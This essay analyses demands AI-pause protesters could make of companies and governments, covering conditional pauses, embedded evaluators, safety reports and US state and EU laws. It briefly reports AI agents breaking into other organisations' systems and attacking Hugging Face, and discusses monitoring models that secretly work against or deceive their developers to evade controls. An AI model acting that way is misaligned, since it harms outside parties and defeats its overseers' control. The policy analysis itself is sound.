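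But a count of chips doesn't show what they are being used for. The New Indian Express' columnist points out that, from outside, a data centre training a new model looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. Inspectors inside could read the records of what each chip ran. They could also monitor the traffic between chips, because a large training run needs thousands of them to exchange results constantly. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise, since the model spends much of that stage attempting problems, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

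These checks would miss chips in a data centre that inspectors don't know about, although sales records and electricity use might lead them to it. They would also miss a researcher's idea for a better algorithm. The columnist compares this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. By the same reasoning, governments could probably verify a pause in large training runs, but would struggle to verify one in all research that makes AI more capable.

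In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies pace themselves by improvements in perplexity, a measure that doesn't depend on chips, and published how its own models had improved over time, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Perplexity tracks ability more closely than a chip count does, but OpenAI's figures cover only the initial training on text and leave out any gains from reinforcement learning. Outsiders would also need to run the test themselves or trust the company. The evaluators whom Amodei has offered to admit to Anthropic's offices could do some of this checking if every other company admitted them too.

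### Asking for the means to slow down later

Many people inside the companies want governments to help build such tools. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The number of signatories passed 1,200 within a day or so, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language.

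The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of them and "they don't want a pause". They want the option to pause if AI starts improving itself faster than people can understand or control it.

Protesters could take up this demand too. It has a clear target, it asks for money and diplomacy rather than a halt, and people who disagree about a pause can still agree that the option should exist. It would also help provide the means of checking that the marchers' word "credibly" leaves out. But a government could fund verification research for years while every company kept training. The statement sets no deadline, and nobody who signed it has to use the tools once they exist. A stronger demand would ask companies to promise now to pause if their rivals do, and ask the government to build the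 tools to verify it.

### A promise by researchers instead of chief executives

The people who train the models could also make a conditional promise. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted in May 2026, describes a pledge by employees to stop work on making models more capable for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab sign. The proposal leaves K and N unspecified. Signatories could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or keep coming to work but do only safety research.

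The author wanted to first survey employees on whether they would sign any version. If enough were willing, a website would check that each signatory worked at a frontier lab but keep their names secret until the condition was met. Until then, it would publish only the number of signatures at each lab, without naming the labs. Researchers could then see the stoppage coming before anyone had to take a public risk. The author modelled this on an agreement among synthetic biologists to halt work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. The post was a request for comments, and its author could not lead the project at the time.

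Counting signatures is much more exact than judging whether a rival has "credibly" paused. But the pledge still depends on every lab. The author's first list had seven: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A thousand signatures at six of them would achieve nothing if nobody signed at the seventh. Chinese researchers might face government scrutiny as well as lose their jobs, so the author asked whether a pledge without them would be worthwhile. One reader estimated that less trustworthy labs were two to five months behind the leaders, and concluded that a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to join.

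Researchers in the United States would also be risking a lot. Someone on an H-1B work visa who lost their job would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and the author had no completely safe way to confirm where someone works without alerting the employer. This risk would also make a researcher's signature persuasive, since a chief executive who makes a conditional statement risks much less. But researchers may be losing their power to slow AI development. Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the company's internal code, and the author agreed with a reader that researchers may not have much longer to make a major impact.

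### Would the promise ever bind anyone?

When "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. A conditional promise largely avoids this problem, because American labs could continue if Chinese labs did. But if he is right that China won't wait, the pause will never begin. Early reactions to Amodei's plan were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. But Amodei had combined his call for cooperation with limits on chip exports to China, so we can't infer much from the newspaper's reaction about how Beijing would answer an offer for both sides to stop on equal terms.

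Stop the AI Race had begun appealing to governments by 14 November, when about 150 people marched in San Francisco for a treaty between the United States and China. According to Enikos' *Stop The AI Race*, one marcher, the former software engineer Zack M. Davis, explained that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gets ahead, and if only the United States does, China gets ahead.

Campaigners who don't want to wait for China could ask American companies for a pause shorter than their lead over Chinese models. Amodei thinks this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week pause would use up just under a quarter of a six-month lead.

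Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop". He is right about short periods. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI also paused in August and September without waiting for anyone. A company that stopped for years would lose much more, and its competitors would carry on developing the technology. Still, a conditional demand gives a company that could slow down today a respectable reason to wait. Protesters can avoid this by asking for a short pause immediately and a promise of a longer one if others join.

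Others suspect that big companies want limits because the limits would benefit them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of "regulatory capture", which means getting the government to write rules that favour your own firm. The journalist Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere, though they could be sincere and still profit from a rule.

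Which companies benefit from a pause depends on what it stops. If every company has to keep its models at their current level, the leaders keep their advantage and can sell their existing models without paying to train new ones. If companies can train anything up to the level of today's best model, the others can catch up and the leaders lose their advantage. The marchers' demand could mean either. Rivals who agree to limit their progress may break competition law, and Amodei has said the US government would need to grant a waiver first, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

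The most serious problem is that the promise costs a company nothing if its rivals never all pause. Suppose a pause would cost the company $10 billion, and each of its five rivals has an independent 80% chance of pausing. All five would pause about 33% of the time, so the promise has an expected cost of about $3.3 billion. If the company is certain that one rival will refuse, the expected cost is zero, and it can take credit for a promise it will never have to keep. It can also withdraw the promise later, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause if its AI became too dangerous.

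Yet if the promise had no downside, the chief executives would have had good reason to make it by now, if only to end the marches on their offices. Their careful wording suggests they think somebody might hold them to it. Protesters could make it harder to give an empty promise by specifying which labs count as rivals, setting a start date and asking each company to admit inspectors before any pause begins, which would burden the company even if its rivals never stopped.

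## What can protesters demand of a single AI company?

A company can meet some demands without waiting for its rivals or for a new law. It can publish its safety tests, end a contract, give outside researchers access, or stop paying for lobbying. None of these would stop it training models, so it can't object that a competitor would overtake it during a pause.

Onlookers can also easily recognise a single company as an opponent. One of Elmore's first two protests was outside Meta's San Francisco building, over its release of models for anyone to download. The other was in a park and was about the British AI summit. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from early 2024, she recalled that 25 people came to the Meta protest and that journalists were far more interested in it than in the other. She wasn't sure why, but thought people understand a complaint more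 easily when they can see who is complaining about whom.

A company might agree to protesters' demands because it depends on its staff, customers, investors and reputation. Campaigners have tried to use all of these, and their clearest success came through employees.

### Keeping a promise it has already made

In May 2024, Google and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. In paragraph VIII, they promised to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, archived by AGORA).

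Google promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on its major releases (Fortune, 2025). On 25 March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. Its head of product for Gemini told a journalist that the release was "experimental", although Google had just offered the model to all its free users. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* records that Google also didn't answer direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had taken part in the testing.

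PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June with the message "Stick to your commitments". In PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), the group wrote that its ultimate goal was still a moratorium, but that it wanted "basic accountability" right away. Volunteers emailed their members of Parliament, and on 29 August the British branch published an open letter with the signatures of 63 politicians from more than ten parties. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) repeated the protest's demands, which were that Google should:

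- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models;
- name the government agencies and outside testers involved with each model, and give the dates of their tests.

These would fill gaps in the Seoul text, which sets no deadline for paragraph VIII and doesn't define deployment. A company could wait a year to explain who tested a model and still claim to have kept its word, so it's hard to call Google's lateness a clear breach. Its silence when journalists asked is easier to criticise. PauseAI drew a similar distinction, accusing Google of violating the spirit of paragraph I, which covers risk assessment before deployment, but of explicitly violating paragraph VIII.

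Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson saying that the company's models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the institute. Google also named three of its outside testers to TIME, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and said that the institute had received the model only after its release. For this one model, the politicians' letter and a reporter's questions had produced much of what the third demand called for. Google's statement did not include a timeline for future reports or a new definition of deployment.

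A few months later, Google gave the institute its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, before releasing it. The letter may have contributed, but nobody outside Google knows what the company would have done without it.

Google was not the only company with late or missing reports. TIME and Nolan gave these examples from 2025:

| Model | Company | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | A short one after 22 days, with details of specific tests after 34 |
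| Deep Research | OpenAI | After 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | None, because OpenAI did not consider it a frontier model |
| Llama 4 | Meta | About as brief as Google's first one |
| Grok 4 | xAI | None by late August, after a July release |

Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group chose Google because it was nearby. The choice makes tactical sense, since British politicians matter more to a company with a large research laboratory in London. But criticism of this kind works best on a company that wants to be known for safety, and a company that has never published much has less to lose. Miller concluded that voluntary commitments weren't working and that Britain needed "real regulation".

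In July 2026, Hassabis proposed that developers share new models with an American standards body 30 days before launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. The proposal depends on the US government setting up the body, so it doesn't by itself commit Google to anything.

### Ending a contract

In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees at the time, so roughly one in thirty had signed.

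The demand suited the people making it because AI engineers were scarce and could find work elsewhere, so managers had to consider how many might leave. Google could meet the demand by letting the contract expire rather than breaking it, and outsiders could easily check whether it had. The victory didn't extend beyond Google, because the Defense Department carried on with other contractors.

PauseAI US protested at OpenAI on 12 February 2024, after the company had removed a ban on military uses from its usage policies and started working with the Pentagon. Elmore planned the protest for the end of the working day so that protesters could talk to employees as they left. She told The Inside View that she would borrow the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which staff had used the previous November to support Altman when the board dismissed him. She suggested that employees who disliked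 the new policy could leave or push for change from inside the company.

She didn't know why OpenAI had changed the policy, or what it was doing for the Pentagon. Her interviewer, Trazzi, who later led the Stop the AI Race marches, thought it was risky to organise a protest without knowing either. He had a point, because a company can answer a general complaint about military work by describing its most harmless project. Google's employees had objected to one project whose purpose they knew. OpenAI never restored the ban, and it has since received a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to Common Dreams (2026).

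In September 2026, protesters objected to contracts for immigration enforcement as well as military work. Government agencies often buy AI through a cloud provider or another software firm, so the AI company that protesters target may have no contract to cancel. Campaigners therefore need to find out which company holds a contract and when it comes up for renewal.

### Letting outsiders in

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access an Anthropic employee has, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These "embedded" evaluators would work inside each company, where they could follow a model's training and question the people responsible for it, whereas outside testers often see a model only when it is nearly ready for release.

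Protesters can't claim much credit for this. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) recounts that Amodei wrote his essay after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced fears about AI. Both companies' models had also broken into other organisations' systems by then. The companies had tried something similar before, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

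Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

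METR's arrangement is more independent. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work in its offices, with company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. They can't see customer data, privileged legal conversations or the models' design, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can remove material in a few narrow categories from METR's reports but can't block publication, and METR can tell the public if it finds the cuts excessive. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

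Over the next three weeks, METR published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report. METR had reviewed the company's risk reports before it had anyone inside Anthropic, so these reviews don't yet show how much the closer access adds.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall far short of what Altman promised.

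| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged legal advice or model designs |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Lasts four months; what employees say is publishable only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
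| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run at first |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour | Lasts six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of OpenAI's four evaluators will check whether the company follows its own safety rules, and they can't read its internal messages. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI denied. Whoever is right, the dispute may make other employees afraid to talk to evaluators, who would then learn less.

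Even with full access, evaluators couldn't be sure that a model is safe. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research explained that evaluators may learn little from test results about how a model behaves in other settings. Still, evaluators inside a company can notice when the company ignores a warning or breaks its own rules, which outsiders would struggle to discover.

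Protesters could now ask OpenAI to give an outside evaluator the terms Anthropic has already given METR. Anthropic gives METR nearly as much access as an employee has and can't veto what METR publishes. OpenAI would have trouble calling these terms impractical when a close rival has accepted them.

### Ending lobbying against regulation

On 10 August 2026, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of OpenAI's new lobbying office, a few blocks from the White House. Police arrested 13 of them about two hours later, according to the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group that had helped train students in organising. One sign read "OpenAI Bought My Senator." Common Dreams reported that OpenAI had lobbied against letting states write their own AI rules and for legal immunity when its technology contributes to mass killing.

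The organisers addressed their demand, "Dump Big Tech", to elected officials. Common Dreams reported no specific demand of OpenAI, so the company had nothing to accept or refuse. A month later OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The sit-in is unlikely to have been the main reason, because the company was also facing criticism over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A company can also favour national rules because they might replace stricter state ones, and the students were objecting to something close to that.

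Protesters could demand that OpenAI publish all its payments to lobbyists and political groups every quarter, or that it drop its opposition to a specific bill before the vote. Outsiders could check some of the published payments, since American companies already have to disclose part of their federal lobbying spending. Money given to a political group that doesn't name its donors would be much harder to trace.

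Investors could add pressure, but there is little sign that they will. Alphabet's shareholders have voted several times on proposals that the company disclose more about its lobbying. Its founders control about half the votes, so the other shareholders can hardly win without them. Many investors may also expect to profit from weaker regulation.

### Could customers force a change?

In 2023 Charlie Harrison, who had studied the European protests against genetically modified crops, gave three reasons why consumer pressure was unlikely to stop AI development. AI companies weren't building their models for short-term profit; OpenAI, for example, had lost $540 million in 2022. People used AI for so many things that a boycott wasn't feasible. And many of the best models were free, so a company lost little when a user left. Harrison still thought consumer pressure might lead companies to adopt particular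 safety policies.

The companies' revenue is now much larger. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects its current income over a full year, passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, and was above $40 billion in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's was above $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. This weakens Harrison's first reason, because companies that have promised investors this kind of growth care about sales, even if they are still spending heavily in the hope of larger profits later.

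The QuitGPT campaign tries to pressure OpenAI by urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. OpenAI's revenue about doubled during a period that included the boycott, so any damage was small compared with its growth. We can't tell how much more the company would have earned without the campaign.

If a million people boycotted OpenAI by cancelling a $20 monthly subscription for a year, the company would lose about $240 million, or 0.6% of $40 billion in annual revenue. A boycott would need almost 17 million cancellations to cost it a tenth of its revenue. Businesses also provide much of an AI company's income, and a firm that has built a model into its own software can't leave as easily as a student can cancel a subscription.

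Harrison's second reason still applies to a boycott of AI as a whole, but a boycott of one company is easier now that several offer similar chatbots. Someone who leaves ChatGPT can use Claude the same day. This gives customers some power over OpenAI's contracts or political donations, but switching does little to slow AI because the money goes to another developer. Free users have also become more valuable to OpenAI since it began showing advertisements to some of them, though most are still worth far less than a subscriber.

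Customers who boycott OpenAI also have to say what it could do to bring them back. Otherwise, it has no more reason to change than if they had lost interest in its products.

### What egg campaigners did differently

Animal welfare groups have pressured individual companies more systematically. Farmers have traditionally kept laying hens in wire cages too small for them to spread their wings. Since the mid-2010s, groups such as The Humane League have asked supermarkets, restaurants and food manufacturers to buy only cage-free eggs by a stated year. When a company refuses, campaigners may protest at its offices or publicise conditions at its suppliers until it agrees. They then publish lists of companies that have reported progress.

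The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of these groups, counted about 89% of the cage-free promises due by 2022 as fulfilled. The coalition has an interest in a high figure, and its count relies largely on what companies report. The share of American laying hens that are cage-free is a separate check. It rose from less than 10% in 2015 to about 40% by 2024, though new state laws caused some of that increase.

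AI campaigners could copy much of this method. For example, they could demand that a company publish its full safety report on the day the public can first use the model. That change is measurable and has a clear deadline. Anyone could track compliance, because the release date and the report are both public. Google's first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been recorded as 22 days late.

AI protesters have far fewer companies to target than cage-free egg campaigners did. Thousands of companies buy eggs, so campaigners could start with those most likely to agree, then tell the next company that its competitors had already promised to go cage-free. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so one refusal leaves out a large part of the industry. It is also harder to judge whether a safety report is any good than to count cage-free hens, so a company could publish a report with no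 useful content on time and still be listed as a success.

AI campaigners may have an advantage over the egg campaigners, because their more modest demands would cost a company less. Cage-free eggs cost more to produce for as long as the company sells them, while a developer that has already tested its model only has to write up the results sooner or release the model a few weeks later. Stopping training would cost far more, and the success of the egg campaigns is little evidence that a company would agree to it.

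### When a company takes a promise back

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models' abilities. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic had written the policy and could rewrite it, though critics could call this a broken promise. In February 2025, Google similarly removed its pledge not to build AI weapons, which it had published after the Project Maven dispute.

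The promise was also a poor guide to what Anthropic did next. Within ten months of dropping it, the company had paused some of its reinforcement learning and delayed its next model. Protesters who judge a company only by its written promises may miss slowdowns like these, but the company can reverse a voluntary slowdown whenever it chooses.

A promise that lasts for years gives a company many chances to change its mind. If the chance of it withdrawing is 15% each year, the promise has about a 44% chance of lasting five years. This favours demands that a company can finish meeting quickly, such as publishing an overdue report. Google abandoned its weapons pledge after seven years, but by then it could no longer renew the Maven contract it had let expire in 2019.

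Protesters can ask for terms that make longer-term promises harder to withdraw. A company could agree to give six months' public notice before weakening a safety policy, and to let its embedded evaluators publish their opinion of the change during that time. It might break that agreement too, but if it complied, employees, customers and politicians would have six months to object before the new policy took effect. A legal requirement for independent audits would go further, because the company couldn't cancel it by rewriting its own policy.

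## What laws short of a pause can protesters demand?

Protesters can demand laws that require AI developers to obtain a licence, undergo audits, report dangerous incidents, protect employees who raise concerns, or pay for the harm their models cause. Three US states and the European Union already have laws that impose some of these duties, so protesters can ask other governments to copy those laws.

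*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compared the three state laws, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) found that Illinois copied New York's fines.

| Law | In effect from | Yearly outside audit | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | No | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
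| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Yes | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| European Union, AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | No, but the European Commission can test models itself | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more |

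Most duties in the state laws apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times PauseAI's old threshold, and that earn over $500 million a year. Illinois counts the computing used for reinforcement learning as well as for the initial training, so a company can't stay under the threshold by treating them as separate training runs. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a developer doesn't need an office in these states to be covered, as long as people there can use its models, so the laws reach every major developer.

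### Licences

Under a licensing law, a developer would need a public agency's permission before training a model, before releasing one, or both. The developer would have to keep to the licence's conditions, and the agency could enforce the law by refusing or withdrawing licences. An agency that licensed training would have to decide before anyone could test the finished model. One that licensed only releases could look at test results, but it would have no say over models that a company was still testing. Models can do harm at that stage too, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

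Licensing would shift the burden of proof to developers, as Elmore wanted a pause to do. Similarly, drug companies must show a regulator that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. If no developer could meet the agency's standard, licensing would amount to a pause.

None of the laws in the table requires a licence. Illinois's law comes closest in its wording, because from January 2027 a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement mainly identifies the company's owners and contacts, and the state cannot reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

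The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The government would have to justify the order at a hearing.

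### Audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers, from January 2028, to publish a framework that explains which abilities would make a model dangerous, how they test for them and what they do if they find them. Every year, each developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has followed its framework and met the Act's related duties. The auditor can read unredacted documents and must describe any significant failures in its report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state attorney general can fine a developer for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework.

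A company therefore complies mostly by doing what it said it would do. If it sets a very high threshold for calling a model dangerous, it can sell a risky model and still pass the audit. Auditors would still catch a company that promised a test and never ran it.

The FRONTIER Act would go further. Federal officials would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the largest developers would need a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are good enough. Trahan's office defines precautions as good enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree, because they would have to weigh new medicines and higher productivity against a small chance of mass death.

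California has made rules for auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills:

- SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for recognising expert auditors. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which states that no developer has to use them.
- AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered ones from selling audits of compliance with state law. An auditor that breaks the rules on independence can lose its place on the register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

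Protesters in California could demand that the legislature add an annual audit to SB 53, starting when the register opens. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required outside audits.

The auditor's independence is a harder problem. Illinois lets a company choose and pay its own auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. The law doesn't define such an interest, so it's unclear whether Anthropic could hire Accenture, with which it runs a joint business group. Any auditor that hopes to be hired again the next year also has a reason to be lenient. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said lawmakers there were working on this problem (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). One solution would be for the state to choose the auditor and bill the developer.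 Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of running its law.

At the same event, Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, said lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure. The California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar objection to AB 1405, calling the bill "premature" because auditors lacked objective standards, according to Citizen Portal. This is a good argument against asking auditors to certify that a model is safe. It's weaker against asking them to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, because that depends more on access to the company's records than on new ways to measure safety.

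### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A developer in Illinois will have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Developers have to report the theft of a model's parameters, or the loss of control of a model, only if it results in death or injury. They also have to report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The only other incident they have to report is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.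 A model that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody might not qualify. Protesters could demand that developers report every such break-in, since a near miss can warn officials before anyone dies. The summary of the FRONTIER Act lists theft of a model's parameters and loss of control with no requirement that anybody be hurt.

The Illinois reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, so the public will see only the anonymous totals that the state will publish each year from 2029. Secrecy may encourage companies to report more, but protest groups won't be able to tell which companies had the incidents.

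Officials may learn of an incident only if an employee tells them, so these laws also protect whistleblowers. Illinois bars a developer from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the Act. California's SB 53 contains a similar ban. The Illinois Act protects only employees whose job involves managing the risk of serious incidents, and only when they speak to a government authority or to certain people inside the company. It would not have protected OpenAI employees' contact with outside evaluators, which two dismissed employees believe was the reason they lost their jobs.

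The Act also sets no fine for retaliation and gives no one a new right to sue. A dismissed employee would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Fiefia's own bill in Utah would have let whistleblowers sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A whistleblower campaign could ask for that right, and for the protection to cover everyone who works on a frontier model.

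### Liability for harm

Liability lets people harmed by an AI system sue its developer for compensation. Courts enforce it, so the government doesn't need a new agency, and no certificate proves that a company has complied. Under ordinary negligence law, the injured person must show that the company's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. Under strict liability, which many countries apply to some defective products and unusually dangerous activities, the company pays even if it was careful.

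Lawmakers can make such cases easier or harder to win. In October 2025 Newsom signed a law that stops AI developers and users from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, according to O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025). Under SB 813 a court may consider that a developer passed an audit, but this doesn't settle the case. If it did, companies would have a strong reason to look for the most lenient auditor.

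Liability works badly for the largest disasters because no company could pay for one. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected bill is only $100 million, so it has a financial reason to spend only a tenth of what the risk would justify on prevention. Nobody could sue after human extinction. Governments could require developers to buy insurance, which would make an insurer examine the risk in advance. But insurers might refuse to cover it at any price.

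Protesters can also demand that lawmakers keep existing liability in place. A legislator doesn't need to draft anything new to promise a vote against the legal immunity that OpenAI has lobbied for.

### What happens to a company that refuses

Illinois's largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, which a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, roughly OpenAI's level in August, takes in every 13 minutes or so. The fine would hardly hurt such a company, though the bad publicity might. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fines could reach $1 million per violation *per day*, or $365 million for a violation that lasted a year. The European Union could fine the same company up to $1.2 billion.

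The EU can also do more than fine developers. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer has to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate these models and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can restrict the sale of a model in the EU or have the model withdrawn. The Commission can't stop a training run in California, but a developer might delay one if it expected to lose access to the EU's 450 million people. The easiest demand for protesters in Europe may be that the Commission use these powers.

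The White House has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which the companies would have internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*, but nobody can fine a company for ignoring it. Still, five leading developers have now signed it and would find it awkward to argue that external audits are unworkable, so protesters could ask each of them to support a law requiring the same measures.

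### Did protests win any of these laws?

There is no good evidence that protests produced any of these laws. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, credited a panel of experts that Governor Newsom had appointed. His office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* doesn't mention protesters. An earlier analysis, the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), listed the organisation Fathom as the bill's source. SB 53 also drew on the panel's advice and industry feedback, according to VINnews' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025).

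Protests may have helped indirectly by making AI a more prominent issue, but so did many other things. Newsom signed the two audit bills within days of the news that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a warning about extinction, though the legislature had already passed both.

### Stopping Congress from overriding the states

A federal law can stop states from making or enforcing their own rules, which is called preemption. This could undo a state campaign's success, so protesters who want to keep a state law may also have to defend it in Washington.

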